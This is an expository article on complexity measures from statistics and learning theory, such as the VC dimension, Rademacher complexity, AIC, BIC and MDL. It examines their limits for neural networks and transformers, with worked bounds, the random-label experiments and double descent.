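# Complexity measures from statistics and learning theory, and how far they apply to neural networks

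## What the measures were for, and why neural networks test them

In statistics and machine learning, a complexity measure is a number that describes a model's flexibility, meaning the range of patterns it can fit. Statisticians and computer scientists devised the best-known ones between the late 1960s and the early 2000s: the VC dimension, Rademacher complexity, the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria (AIC and BIC) and minimum description length (MDL). All of them address the concern that a model flexible enough to fit its data closely may have fitted chance patterns, and will then predict new cases badly. Neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units joined by adjustable numbers called weights, are a hard case for these measures because large networks can fit almost anything and still predict well.

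### Training error, true error and log-loss

Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2024), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory*, use medical records as their example. Each record holds two biological markers and a label for whether the patient has a disease. A learning algorithm takes a training set of these records and returns a function that predicts the label from the markers. The training error is the share of training records that the function mislabels. The true error is the probability that it mislabels a new record from the same source. Nobody can observe the true error directly, so people estimate it with the test error, which is the function's error rate on records held back from training.

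The generalisation gap is the error on new data minus the error on the training data. A function that misclassifies 2% of its training records and 10% of new ones has a gap of 8 percentage points. A function that predicts "healthy" for every patient has almost no gap but may be useless. The definition also assumes that new records come from the same population as the training records. People in high-altitude cities have lower blood oxygen than people at sea level, so a model trained on one group may fail on the other for reasons unrelated to its complexity.

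Overfitting happens when a model adapts to the noise in its sample. In *Model Selection Techniques*, Ding, Tarokh and Yang (2018) simulated time series in which each value depended on the previous three, plus noise, and then fitted models that used from one to fifteen previous values. The error on the fitted data fell steadily as the models grew, but the error on new data was lowest for models that used three previous values, because the extra coefficients in the larger models had fitted noise.

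Log-loss is a finer way to score a model that gives probabilities than counting its mistakes. For each example, it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the right answer. The unit is the nat for natural logarithms and the bit for base 2, and one bit is about 0.69 nats. A model that gave the right label a probability of one half has a loss of 1 bit. At a probability of 0.99 the loss is only about 0.01 nats, and at 0.01 it is 4.6 nats, or 6.6 bits, so log-loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

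An ideal code can transmit an outcome in about as many bits as the outcome's log-loss. The total log-loss over a training set is therefore roughly the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the inputs and the model. Maximum likelihood means choosing the parameters that minimize this total.

### Four different jobs

*To Explain or to Predict?* (2011) points out that people almost always treat AIC and BIC as competitors, although the two criteria estimate different things. Much the same is true of other complexity measures.

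The VC dimension and Rademacher complexity are used to guarantee a small gap between training error and true error. Such a guarantee is hard to give because the algorithm picks its function after seeing the data. For a single function fixed in advance, the training error approaches the true error as the data grows, for the same reason that the share of heads in many coin tosses approaches one half. But a search through many functions tends to end at one whose training error is low partly by luck. A guarantee that does not depend on how the search works therefore has to cover the whole hypothesis class, the set of all functions a model can compute as its parameters vary.

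In *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities*, Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971) worked out when frequencies approach probabilities for every member of a class at once, whatever the distribution of the data. They had announced the results in 1968. The VC dimension, named after them, is the largest number of points that functions in the class can label in every possible way. The pseudo-dimension, which goes back to David Pollard's work in the 1980s, extends the idea to functions with real-valued outputs. Rademacher complexity measures how closely some function in the class can match random noise on a sample. Bartlett and Mendelson (2002) developed it in *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities*, alongside work that Vladimir Koltchinskii published in 2001.

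The statistician Hirotugu Akaike introduced AIC in papers of 1973 and 1974 as a way to choose the candidate model that will predict best. AIC estimates the log-loss on new data, while a VC guarantee gives an upper bound on the error. Ding and colleagues see this as the major difference between the two traditions. In model selection, the training loss plus the penalty should approach the true loss as data accumulate, whereas an upper bound only has to stay above it.

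BIC is for choosing the model with the most support from the data. Schwarz (1978), in *Estimating the Dimension of a Model*, derived it from the probability of the data under a model, averaged over the model's possible parameter values. MDL, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in the same year, is for finding the model that compresses the data most. Grünwald and Roos (2019), in *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, summarize the principle as the idea that the best explanation of a set of data is the shortest description of it. In Rissanen's original version, the description has two parts, the model and then the data encoded with the model's help, so a model that takes more bits to state is preferred only if it saves more than that many bits in encoding the data.

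These jobs can call for different models even in simple cases. Ding and colleagues repeated their simulation with series in which each value depended on the previous ten. The true model also predicted best with 2,000 or 3,000 observations, but not with 100 or 500, which were too few to estimate ten coefficients well enough. With so few observations, a rule for finding the true model and a rule for finding the best predictor should disagree. *Model Selection and Multiple Testing* (2015) tentatively suggests using each rule for the purpose it was introduced to serve. That advice is harder to follow with neural networks, since nobody supposes that a network with a million weights is the true process behind a set of photographs.

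### Why counting parameters worked

Schwarz had in mind problems such as choosing the degree of a polynomial, or how many past steps to include in a Markov chain (a process whose next state depends only on its recent ones). Maximum likelihood always picks the largest candidate in such problems, because a larger model can fit anything a smaller one can. A sensible rule therefore has to penalize size, and the number of parameters is the obvious measure of it. For example, a polynomial with ten coefficients can pass exactly through any ten points at different horizontal positions, and each additional coefficient lets it fit one more point.

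For models of this kind, the parameter count is also a roughly accurate measure of complexity. According to *Revisiting minimum description length complexity in overparameterized models* (2020), a range of complexity measures reduce to counting parameters in linear regression when there are fewer input variables than data points and the inputs do not nearly duplicate one another. More elaborate measures are also linked to the parameter count. *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) notes that the VC dimension is roughly proportional to the number of parameters for many models and grows with it in various kinds of neural network, and that known bounds on Rademacher complexity also grow with it.

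### The difficulty with overparameterised networks

A model is overparameterised when it has more parameters than training examples, and it interpolates when it fits the training data perfectly. *Gibbs-Based Information Criteria and the Over-Parameterized Regime* (Chen, Bu and Wornell, 2023) describes the classical view as a U-shaped curve, in which error on new data falls as a model grows, reaches a minimum at some moderate size and then rises. On this view, an overparameterised model that interpolates should have high error on new data. Yet many such neural networks predict real labels well, even though they can also fit random ones. Their test error can even fall again as they grow past the point of a perfect fit, which researchers call double descent.

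An example network has 1,000,000 weights in 10 layers and learns from 50,000 training images to sort pictures into 10 classes. It is tiny by current standards, but it has 20 weights for every training image. A polynomial with the same ratio would have 200 coefficients fitted to ten points. Blind guessing among ten equally common classes gives an error of 90% and a log-loss of 3.3 bits per image, or about 166,000 bits for the whole training set.

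A short calculation shows what becomes of a class-wide guarantee at this size. If a computer stores each weight in 64 bits, the example network has at most 2 to the power of 64,000,000 different settings, a number whose natural logarithm is about 44.4 million. For a finite class, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues give a bound on the gap that holds for every function at once. Leaving out a negligible term for the level of confidence, it is the square root of twice that logarithm divided by the number of examples:

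√(2 × 44,400,000 / 50,000) ≈ 42

A sharper constant would halve the bound but still leave it above 1. Researchers call such a bound vacuous, because an error rate cannot exceed 1 whatever the model is. It would take nearly 90 million images for the same formula to give a bound below 1.

The bound is still true, but it is large because it covers every function the network could compute, including those that memorise noise, while training returns only one. Allerbo and Schön (2026), in *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity*, complain that people often overlook this distinction between the complexity of a model and the complexity of a single learned function. A complex model can always produce a simple function, for example when all its parameters are set to zero. The distinction mattered less in the classical cases, where models had few parameters and plenty of data, so the learned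 function was nearly as complex as the model allowed.

Researchers disagree about how deep the difficulty goes. In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) agrees that the VC dimension and Rademacher complexity fail to explain how networks behave, but denies that this behaviour is unique to networks. Wilson's example is a polynomial of degree 150 with a heavier penalty on the higher powers. It fits simple data with a simple curve, yet it can also fit pure noise perfectly. Wilson argues that the size of the class matters less than which of its members the fitting procedure prefers, and that older theory already covers such preferences. That theory includes PAC-Bayes bounds, which are guarantees for a randomised predictor that depend on how far it has moved from a distribution fixed before training.

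The polynomial is good evidence that flexibility alone does no harm. It cannot show that networks have a comparable preference for simple functions. Wilson supports that claim with bounds of this older type that are non-vacuous for models with millions and even billions of parameters. If those bounds hold up, the problem is measuring the complexity of a whole class of functions, and other ways of measuring complexity remain worthwhile.

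### Four tests of transfer

A measure from classical statistics might fail on neural networks in several separate ways, so it helps to check whether its assumptions hold, whether anyone can compute it, whether the resulting number is informative, and whether it ranks networks in the same order as their test error. These four tests condense seven requirements for theories of generalisation that Valle-Pérez and Louis (2020) set out in *Generalization bounds for deep learning*.

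The measures depend on quite different assumptions. The VC guarantee needs little more than independent examples from one fixed distribution. The standard derivations of AIC and BIC need more, including a number of parameters that stays fixed while the data grow without limit, as Chen and colleagues set out. A network with 20 weights per image is far from meeting that condition. The formulas still produce a number when their conditions fail, so the failure is easy to miss.

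The simplest criteria are the easiest to compute. AIC takes moments to calculate for any network that assigns probabilities. Estimating Rademacher complexity requires solving an optimisation problem over the whole class of functions, which Bartlett and Mendelson described as difficult in the cases of practical interest. Allerbo and Schön still call both Rademacher complexity and the VC dimension difficult or even impossible to compute in practice. People then use upper bounds instead, so a huge value may reflect a loose bound more than anything about the network.

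What counts as informative depends on what the measure is for. A guarantee on the error should at least be below 100%, and for the example network a guarantee above 90%, the error rate of blind guessing, would also be of little use. The 2021 survey *Model Complexity of Deep Learning* judged that the VC dimension and Rademacher complexity of deep models are always too high to offer much practical guidance. AIC, BIC and MDL do not give an upper bound on the error, so they need other standards. An AIC penalty is informative if it is close to the actual gap in log-loss, and a BIC score is informative if it is close to the averaged probability that it approximates. An MDL description of the example network's training labels is informative if it takes fewer than the 166,000 bits that blind guessing would need.

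A measure orders two networks correctly if the one with the lower value also has the lower test error. Valle-Pérez and Louis want a prediction to follow the true error when the data become harder, when the training set grows, and when the architecture or training method changes. A measure could do this and still be wrong about every individual error rate. It also does not need a proof that it bounds the error. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019) compared more than 40 measures, including some without such a proof.

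A measure may pass one of these tests and fail another. The finite-class bound for the example network rests on assumptions that ordinary image data can plausibly meet, and it takes one line to compute, but it is vacuous. Valle-Pérez and Louis cite a 2019 result by Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter in which some common bounds based on the size of the weights, though valid theorems, rose as the training set grew while the measured error fell. How much a failure matters depends on the use. Someone choosing between architectures can use a measure without a proof if it ranks them correctly and is quick to compute, but certifying an error rate requires a proof.

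## VC dimension and pseudo-dimension of neural networks

The finite-class bound for the example network counted every possible setting of its weights. That count would be infinite if the weights were real numbers, and even when finite it is larger than necessary, because many settings give a set of images the same labels. Vapnik and Chervonenkis counted the distinct labellings instead.

### Shattering and the growth function

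A hypothesis class whose functions label each input 0 or 1 shatters a set of m points if its functions can produce all 2ᵐ labellings of that set. The growth function Π(m) is the largest number of labellings that the class can produce on any set of m points. The VC dimension is the largest m for which Π(m) equals 2ᵐ, and it is infinite if there is no largest m.

Straight lines in the plane are the usual example. A line labels the points on one side 1 and the points on the other side 0. Lines can produce all eight labellings of three points that form a triangle, because a line can separate any corner from the other two or leave all three on the same side. They cannot do this for three points in a row, since no line separates the middle point from both ends, but the VC dimension requires only one suitable set of three. For any four points, some labelling is impossible. If one point lies inside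 the triangle formed by the others, no line can separate it from all three. If the four points are the corners of a convex quadrilateral, no line can separate one pair of opposite corners from the other pair. The VC dimension of lines in the plane is therefore 3.

Above the VC dimension, the growth function falls far behind 2ᵐ. Lines can produce 14 of the 16 labellings of four points, but at most 92 of the 1,024 labellings of ten points. By Sauer's lemma, a class of VC dimension d can produce at most

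C(m,0) + C(m,1) + … + C(m,d)

labellings of m points, where C(m,i) is the number of ways to choose i points out of m. The reason is that a class never produces more labellings of a set than the set has shattered subsets (counting the empty one), and no shattered subset has more than d points. When m is at least d, the sum is no larger than (em/d)ᵈ, which is a polynomial in m. For lines and 100,000 points it comes to about 1.7 × 10¹⁴, out of 2 to the power of 100,000 conceivable labellings.

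### From labellings to a bound on the gap

The true error depends on every possible input, while the growth function counts labellings only of finite sets. Vapnik and Chervonenkis solved this problem by imagining a second sample of n examples, the same size as the training set. If a function's training error is far from its true error, its error rates on the two samples will probably also differ substantially. It is then enough to consider these 2n points, which the class can label in at most Π(2n) ways.

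Now toss a coin for each training example to decide whether to swap it with its counterpart in the second sample. All the examples are independent and come from the same distribution, so the swaps make no difference to the probabilities. For any single labelling, a large difference between the two error rates requires the coins to fall very unevenly, and the probability of that shrinks exponentially with n. Adding up over all the labellings, the probability that any function in the class has a gap larger than ε is at most

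4 × Π(2n) × exp(−nε²/8)

For lines and 50,000 training points, this means that with 95% probability the training error of every line is within 7.7 percentage points of its true error. The argument doesn't depend on the shape of the data distribution, so the guarantee holds for every distribution.

With Sauer's bound in place of Π(2n), the gap is of order √(d log(n/d)/n). Later proofs removed the logarithm, which leaves a gap of order √(d/n). *Proper sample compression schemes for VC classes* (Chernikov, 2026) uses this sharper bound as a standard tool, in the form of a sample of order d/ε² for a gap of ε.

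The VC dimension also limits what any learning method can achieve. Suppose a class shatters d points, and the data consist of these points in equal proportions, with labels fixed beforehand by coin tosses. The class shatters the points, so some function in it makes no errors. But a learner that has seen only half the points has no information about the other labels and will get about half of them wrong, for a true error of about 25%. Therefore, no method can do well on every distribution if it sees far fewer than d examples.

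### Real-valued outputs and the sine family

The pseudo-dimension applies directly to a network's real-valued output, before it is converted into a class label. It is the largest m for which there are m input points, each with its own threshold, such that the functions under study can produce every pattern of values above and below the thresholds. Functions of the form ax + b have pseudo-dimension 2, because lines can produce all four patterns at two distinct points, whatever the thresholds, but cannot produce all eight at any three points.

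The pseudo-dimension of a network is also the VC dimension of a slightly larger network. The larger network subtracts an extra input, y, from the original output at x, and labels the pair (x, y) 1 exactly when the result is positive. Since this adds only one connection, bounds on the VC dimension also hold, almost unchanged, for the pseudo-dimension. *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues, 2017) treats the two as equal for a fixed architecture, so its results apply to both.

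Neither dimension has to be close to the number of parameters. The functions that equal 1 when sin(wx) is positive and 0 otherwise have a single parameter, w, and infinite VC dimension. They can give any labels to the points 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on, up to any finite number of points. The required w is π plus π × 10ⁱ for each point 10⁻ⁱ that should have the label 0. For example, w = 101π gives 0.01 the label 0 and its two neighbours the label 1, because the products wx are 10.1π, 1.01π and 0.101π, whose sines are positive, negative and positive. Each digit of w/π except the last controls one label, and w/π can have any number of digits.

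So having a finite number of parameters does not by itself guarantee a finite VC dimension. For a network, the VC dimension depends heavily on the activation function, the non-linear function that each unit applies to the weighted sum of its inputs.

### Counting the labellings of a ReLU network

The most common activation function is the ReLU, which returns its input when that is positive and zero otherwise. Bartlett and colleagues proved that a ReLU network with W weights and L layers has a VC dimension of at most order WL log W. They fix m inputs and count how many different labellings the network can give them as its weights change.

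For example, suppose a network has one input, two ReLU units with weights w₁ and w₂, and an output that combines the two units with weights w₃ and w₄. When the input is 1, the signs of w₁ and w₂ determine which units are active, dividing the weight space into four regions. Within each region, the output is a polynomial in the weights: w₁w₃ + w₂w₄ where both w₁ and w₂ are positive, w₁w₃ where only w₁ is positive, w₂w₄ where only w₂ is positive, and zero where both are negative.

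In a deeper network the same thing happens layer by layer. Once we fix which first-layer units are active for each of the m inputs, the sums arriving at the second layer are polynomials of degree 2 in the weights. Their signs divide each region into smaller ones, and the degree rises by one with every layer. By a lemma that goes back to Hugh Warren in 1968, m polynomials of degree at most k in v variables, with v no larger than m, have at most 2(2emk/v)ᵛ combinations of signs, which limits the number of regions. When m is much larger than v, this is far below 2ᵐ. Multiplying the counts for all the layers gives an upper bound on the number of labellings. If the network shatters the m inputs, this upper bound must be at least 2ᵐ, and solving for m gives the bound on the VC dimension.

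The bound depends on depth because the polynomials at each layer involve all the weights up to that layer. Each weight therefore counts at its own layer and at every later one, so weights near the input count the most times. This does not happen with threshold units, which output only 0 or 1. Their outputs are constant within a region, so the sums at the next layer depend only on that layer's weights. For networks of threshold units, the VC dimension is at most of order W log W, whatever the depth, and some such networks reach that order.

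A two-class version of the example network, with a single output, has W = 1,000,000 and L = 10. Leaving out constants and taking logarithms to base 2, WL log W is about 200 million, while the training set has 50,000 images. Bartlett and colleagues also give a version of the bound with explicit constants, which comes to about 130 million if nine hidden layers of equal width hold nearly all the weights. With threshold units, the bound is W log W, again without constants. This is about 20 million, or 400 times the number of images.

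### A lower bound from stored bits

Bartlett and colleagues constructed ReLU networks whose VC dimension comes close to these large upper bounds, so a tighter proof could not lower the bounds much.

Each input to the network specifies the row and column of one cell in a table of zeros and ones with n rows and m columns, and the network must return the entry in that cell. If suitable weights exist for every possible table, the network shatters all nm inputs. The construction stores each row in a single weight as a binary fraction, so the row 1, 0, 1, 1 becomes 0.1011. The first layer selects the weight for the row, and the remaining layers extract the digit for the column.

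Bartlett, Vitaly Maiorov and Ron Meir published an earlier construction in 1998 that extracted one digit at a time and gave a lower bound of order WL. The newer one extracts r digits at a time. It divides the range from 0 to 1 into 2ʳ equal intervals and uses a few ReLU units per interval to detect whether the number lies there, which determines the first r digits. The remainder then goes to the next block of layers. This takes more units but fewer layers, and it raises the lower bound to order WL log(W/L), which matches the upper bound up to a constant factor for any network of realistic shape. Bit extraction cannot do better than this. The last digit of a whole number changes each time the number goes up by one, so over all m-digit numbers it changes 2ᵐ − 1 times. A ReLU network's output has enough straight pieces to follow that many changes only if m is at most of order L log(W/L).

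The theorem gives exact counts of layers and parameters, so it can be applied at the scale of the example network. If each row has 12 digits and the network extracts all 12 at once, it needs eight layers. Of a million parameters, about 94,000 go into extracting and selecting digits, which leaves room for about 906,000 rows. The network then shatters nearly 10.9 million inputs. The weights that store the rows have only 12 binary digits each, so the construction, unlike the sine family, does not need unlimited precision.

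This network has a separate input for every row and is very unlike an image classifier. An ordinary network of the same size may have a much smaller VC dimension, but probably not one small enough to give a useful bound. By Sauer's lemma, a class that can produce more than half of all labellings of n points has a VC dimension of at least about n/2. Large networks can fit most random labellings of their 50,000 training images, so their VC dimension d is at least about 25,000. This makes √(d/n) at least about 0.7 before any constants are included. Once d reaches 2n, Sauer's lemma no longer rules out any labelling of the two samples, and the formula of Vapnik and Chervonenkis gives a vacuous gap of about 3.3 however large n is.

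### Transformers

Most language models are transformers, networks that read a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) and apply the same weights at every position. Their attention layers let each position draw on information from other positions. The number of weights does not depend on the length of the input, but Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers*, show that the number of examples needed for learning does, though only logarithmically.

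Their result is for hard attention, in which each position reads only from the positions with the highest score. Language models mostly use softmax attention, a weighted average over all positions. For a transformer with W weights, L layers and inputs of T tokens, Yang and colleagues prove an upper bound on the VC dimension of order LW log(TW). The proof extends the region-counting argument for ReLU networks. In addition to the signs that determine which units are active, the proof also uses the sign of the difference between the attention scores of every pair of positions. This adds on the order of T³ polynomials at each layer, but the bound depends on that number only through its logarithm.

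The proof of the lower bound, which is of order LW log(TW/L), uses the input as a lookup table. An input with T positions can list every possible labelling of about log T items. The weights only have to store the address of the right labelling, so one attention step determines about log T labels, and the construction repeats this at every layer. For a transformer with a million weights and ten layers, LW log(TW) is about 300 million at 1,000 tokens and 400 million at a million tokens, so making the input a thousand times longer increases it by only a third.

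Yang and colleagues also study chain of thought, in which the model writes out T′ tokens, ending with the answer. The usual training method, called teacher forcing, has the model predict each token from the correct tokens before it. In use, the model continues from its own tokens and only the answer counts. In the worst case, no other way of learning from the written steps reduces the number of examples needed by more than a small factor. For a fixed error rate, teacher forcing needs on the order of LW log((T+T′)W) examples, and every method that learns from the same data needs at least on the order of LW log((T+T′)W/L). The proof of the lower bound uses tasks in which the written steps are the same whatever the right answers are. The steps in a real worked solution usually give some information about the answer, and the theorem doesn't establish how much they help in that case.

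The method does not extend to softmax attention, whose exponentials are not polynomials. *VC Dimension and Expressivity of Real-Valued Transformers* (Dooley, Yang and colleagues, 2026) handles that case with results from geometry that allow exponentials. Each pair of positions contributes an exponential, so the number of exponentials is proportional to n² for an input of length n. The bound depends on the square of that number, so for a fixed architecture the VC dimension is at most of order n⁴. The paper also constructs transformers whose VC dimension is at least of order n, but it lets the position encodings vary from function to function, while Yang and colleagues keep them fixed. The gap between n and n⁴ is large, so much less is known about softmax attention than about hard attention.

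Even the loose bound is enough for Dooley and colleagues to conclude that transformers cannot express all symmetric functions on six symbols. These functions depend only on how often each symbol occurs in the input. As a class, they have a VC dimension of order n⁵, which is more than any fixed transformer can reach on long inputs. A transformer also cannot read the k-th binary digit of a number in its input if k grows faster than n⁴, even with unlimited precision.

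### Sample compression

A learner can sometimes discard most of its training set and still recover every label in it. For example, if a learner draws the smallest upright rectangle around all the positive examples in the plane, at most four of them determine the rectangle, one for each side. Cai, Gupta and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes* to introduce sample compression schemes, which Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth proposed in 1986.

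A sample compression scheme has a compressor, which keeps at most k of the training examples and perhaps a few extra bits of information, and a reconstructor, which turns these into a function that labels every training example correctly. The scheme must work for any training set that some function in the class fits perfectly, and k must not depend on the size of the training set.

Compression of this kind guarantees a low true error. For any given choice of which examples to keep, the reconstructed function does not depend on the others, so the others serve as test data. There are few enough ways to choose a small number of examples out of n that a bound covering every choice is only slightly weaker than a bound for one. Up to logarithmic factors, a scheme of size k needs roughly k/ε examples to bring the true error down to ε. The best possible learner for a class of VC dimension d needs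 order d/ε.

Sally Floyd and Warmuth conjectured in 1995 that every class has a scheme of size proportional to d, which would make the two figures nearly agree. In 2016, Shay Moran and Amir Yehudayoff gave the first scheme for general classes whose size depended on d alone, but its size was exponential in d. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* still described the gap as exponential in October 2026. In November, Cai and colleagues proved that order d² log² d examples and order d log² d extra bits are enough.

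Their reconstructor takes a weighted vote among functions in the class. It and the compressor use the same fixed ordering of the class. The compressor keeps some examples without their labels, and for each labelling of these that the class can produce, the first function in the ordering that produces it becomes a candidate. By Sauer's lemma, q unlabelled examples give at most (q+1)ᵈ candidates, and the reconstructor can find them all from the unlabelled examples alone. The compressor also keeps on the order of d log d labelled examples, which determine the weights of the vote. It picks these one at a time, always taking the training example on which the current weighted vote does worst, and candidates that misclassify that example lose weight.

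Choosing the unlabelled examples is the difficult part. They divide the class into groups of functions that agree on every example chosen so far, and the compressor adds more examples in rounds until the candidates can support an accurate vote. Each round that does not end the process spreads probability more evenly over the groups, which raises the entropy of the distribution by more than 1/128 of a bit. Sauer's lemma limits the number of groups and therefore the entropy, so the process must stop after order d log d rounds. Each round adds order d log d examples, for a total of order d² log² d.

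This proof was found by Cogentic, an AI system of cooperating agents running on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon model. Cai and colleagues gave it the conjecture without hints. Cogentic first found a scheme of order d¹⁶, ignoring logarithmic factors, then improved it to d⁶, to d³ and, in two further steps, to the final bound, for about $344. Cai and colleagues then simplified the proof. Chernikov noted later in November that the linear conjecture remains open. A linear bound would be the best possible up to constants, because a scheme without extra bits needs at least d/5 examples for every class.

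Even a linear scheme would be of little use for the example network. If d is in the millions, storing all 50,000 images takes less space than any compression that the theorem guarantees. These schemes have to work for every data set that the class can fit, but a single trained network may have a much shorter description, and bounds based on codelength make use of this.

### What transfers to trained networks

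As a guarantee for a trained network, the VC dimension passes the tests of assumptions and computation if an upper bound is enough. The order of that bound can be calculated from the numbers of weights and layers. However, the resulting number is uninformative for networks like the example. It also ranks networks badly because it depends only on the architecture. A network trained on real labels has the same VC dimension as the same network trained on random labels, although only the first can predict anything. The bound also rises with every added weight or layer, even when the larger network predicts better.

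The pseudo-dimension has the same weaknesses as the VC dimension. Both remain useful for questions about everything an architecture could compute, where it helps that they don't depend on the data. One such question is how many examples a method needs to succeed on every distribution, as in the chain-of-thought result. Another is how closely networks of a given size can approximate a given family of functions.

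*A general approximation lower bound in L^p norm* (Achour, Foucault and colleagues, 2022) proves lower limits on approximation error for a wide range of function families. To come within ε of every function in a rich family, a network must be able to produce about as many clearly different functions as the family contains, and its pseudo-dimension limits how many it can produce. One such family consists of functions of D inputs whose values change no faster than a fixed rate. Even with the best weights, a ReLU network with W weights and L layers has an error of at least about (LW)^(−1/D) on the worst function in this family, ignoring logarithmic factors. With ten inputs, halving this lower limit requires multiplying LW by about 1,000. For threshold units the limit depends on W alone, so adding layers without adding weights does not lower it. Earlier work had proved similar limits for the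 largest error at any input, and had used bit extraction to build ReLU networks that nearly reach them. The 2022 paper extends the limits to the average error, where the earlier argument fails.

In *Approximation Error Upper and Lower Bounds for Hölder Class with Transformers*, He, Jiao and colleagues (2026) apply the same reasoning to standard transformers with softmax attention. For functions of this kind with eight inputs, their lower bound on the number of blocks (an attention layer followed by an ordinary one) grows fourfold each time the permitted error halves. The number of blocks in their own construction grows 256-fold, so the number actually needed could grow at any rate between the two.

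## Fitting random labels, and adding parameters beyond a perfect fit

A large VC dimension means that suitable weights exist for each of a huge number of labellings, but not that ordinary training would find them. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues tested whether training does find them in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), by training standard image classifiers on random labels.

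### The random-label experiments

Most of the experiments used CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small colour training images in 10 classes. The networks had between 1.2 and 1.7 million weights, so they were close in size to the example network. Two were convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image, and two were fully connected. Zhang and colleagues trained each network on the true labels and then on a copy of the data in which a random class replaced every label. Without any regularisation, the results in percent were:

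| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 85.75 | 100.00 | 9.78 |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39 | 100.00 | 10.48 |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

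All four networks also fitted the true labels perfectly. For Inception, the generalisation gap was therefore about 14 percentage points with true labels and 90 with random ones. Training on random labels used the same learning rate schedule and took only a small constant factor longer. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, the network still fitted the training set perfectly, and its test error rose steadily towards 90% as the share of random labels grew.

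The networks also reached zero training error when the pixels of each image were shuffled in a different random order, and when they were replaced with random noise. The networks fit these images faster than real photographs with random labels, possibly because photographs of the same kind of object resemble one another and are harder to assign to different classes. On ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network learned 95.2% of the random labels. Its test accuracy was 0.11%, about what guessing would give.

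Regularisation, meaning any device that steers training away from overly complicated functions, seems to explain only part of the good performance on real labels. Common examples are weight decay, which penalises large weights, and data augmentation, which trains on randomly altered copies of the images. Switching both off lowered Inception's test accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 89.05% to 85.75%. On ImageNet its accuracy fell further, from 77.84% to 59.80%, but data augmentation alone brought it back to 72.95%. Regularisation also did not reliably prevent memorisation, since Inception still fitted random labels perfectly with weight decay on, although AlexNet failed to fit them. Architecture mattered more, since the convolutional networks did far better on new images than fully connected networks of similar size that fitted the training data equally well.

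### A small network that fits any labels

Zhang and colleagues also proved that a ReLU network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can produce any outputs on any n distinct inputs, where d is the number of values in each input. This is stronger than having a VC dimension of n, because it holds for every set of n points.

The construction first uses d weights to turn each input into a single number, chosen so that no two inputs get the same number. It then gives each of n hidden units a threshold just below a different input's number. A unit is active only for inputs above its threshold, so the input with the lowest number activates one unit, the next lowest activates two, and so on. The n output weights can then be set one at a time, each correcting the output for one more input without changing the outputs for inputs with lower numbers.

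For example, suppose three inputs have the numbers 1, 2 and 3, the thresholds are 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, and the required outputs are 1, 0 and 1. The first output weight must be 2, because 2 × 0.5 = 1. At the second input, the first unit contributes 2 × 1.5 = 3, so the second weight must be −6 to cancel it. The third weight is then 10.

CIFAR-10 images, cropped as in the experiments, have 2,352 values each, so this network could fit any two-class labelling of all 50,000 images with 102,352 weights, about a tenth as many as the example network has. The proof only shows that such weights exist, and the experiments were needed to show that training finds weights that fit random labels.

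### What follows for complexity measures

Replacing the labels raised the gap from 14 points to 90 without changing the architecture, the training method or the images. A measure that depends only on those three things has the same value in both cases, so it cannot explain the difference. This applies to the VC dimension and to Rademacher complexity, which is close to its maximum for a class that can fit random labels. It also applies to uniform stability, which measures the most that replacing one training example could change the result.

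The experiments do not rule out measures that use the true labels or the learned function. In Wilson's example, the marginal likelihood (the averaged probability of the data that BIC approximates) falls as more labels are randomised, both for a neural network and for a Gaussian process. A Gaussian process is an older kind of model that assigns probabilities directly to functions. So at least one long-established measure can distinguish true labels from random ones. The Gaussian process can also fit noisy CIFAR-10 labels perfectly and still predict reasonably well, which supports Wilson's view that neural networks are not unusual in doing so.

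### Double descent

If capacity alone does not determine the gap between training and test error, a larger network won't necessarily predict worse. In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) tracked test error as models grew past a perfect fit and named the pattern double descent.

Their simplest models had a first layer of fixed random features, so training adjusted only the output coefficients. With 10,000 training images of handwritten digits, the test error first followed the classical U-shaped curve as features were added. It peaked at 10,000 features, just enough to fit the data exactly, where the model was useless as a classifier. With more features, the error fell again and ended below the lowest point of the U.

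For a network with one trained hidden layer, 4,000 images and 10 classes, the threshold for a perfect fit was about 40,000 weights, or one for each combination of image and class. By the same rule, the threshold for the example network would be 500,000 weights. The network has only twice that many, although it has 20 weights per image. The rule applies to matching all ten outputs exactly, and getting the class right can take far fewer weights. For ImageNet, the rule gives a threshold of about a billion weights, but the Inception network that Zhang and colleagues used classified 99.5% of the training images correctly with only about 25 million.

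In *Deep Double Descent* (2019), Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues found the same pattern in larger networks. They varied the width of ResNet18, a standard image network, from 1 to its usual 64, and trained each version on CIFAR-10 with 15% of the labels changed to wrong ones. The test error peaked at about the width where the training error reached zero. With the original labels, the peak on CIFAR-10 flattened into a plateau, but the test error on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, still peaked. Longer training could have the same effect as greater width. The test error of a large network fell, rose and fell again during training.

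Adding data can make predictions worse, because a larger training set takes a larger model to fit, which moves the peak in test error to larger models. Some translation models did worse with 18,000 training examples than with 4,000. Such effects mostly disappear if training stops when the test error is lowest, although Nakkiran and colleagues still found a peak for ResNets on CIFAR-100. Early stopping is common, which helps explain why the peak attracted little attention for so long, though *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020) cites work on it from as early as 1989.

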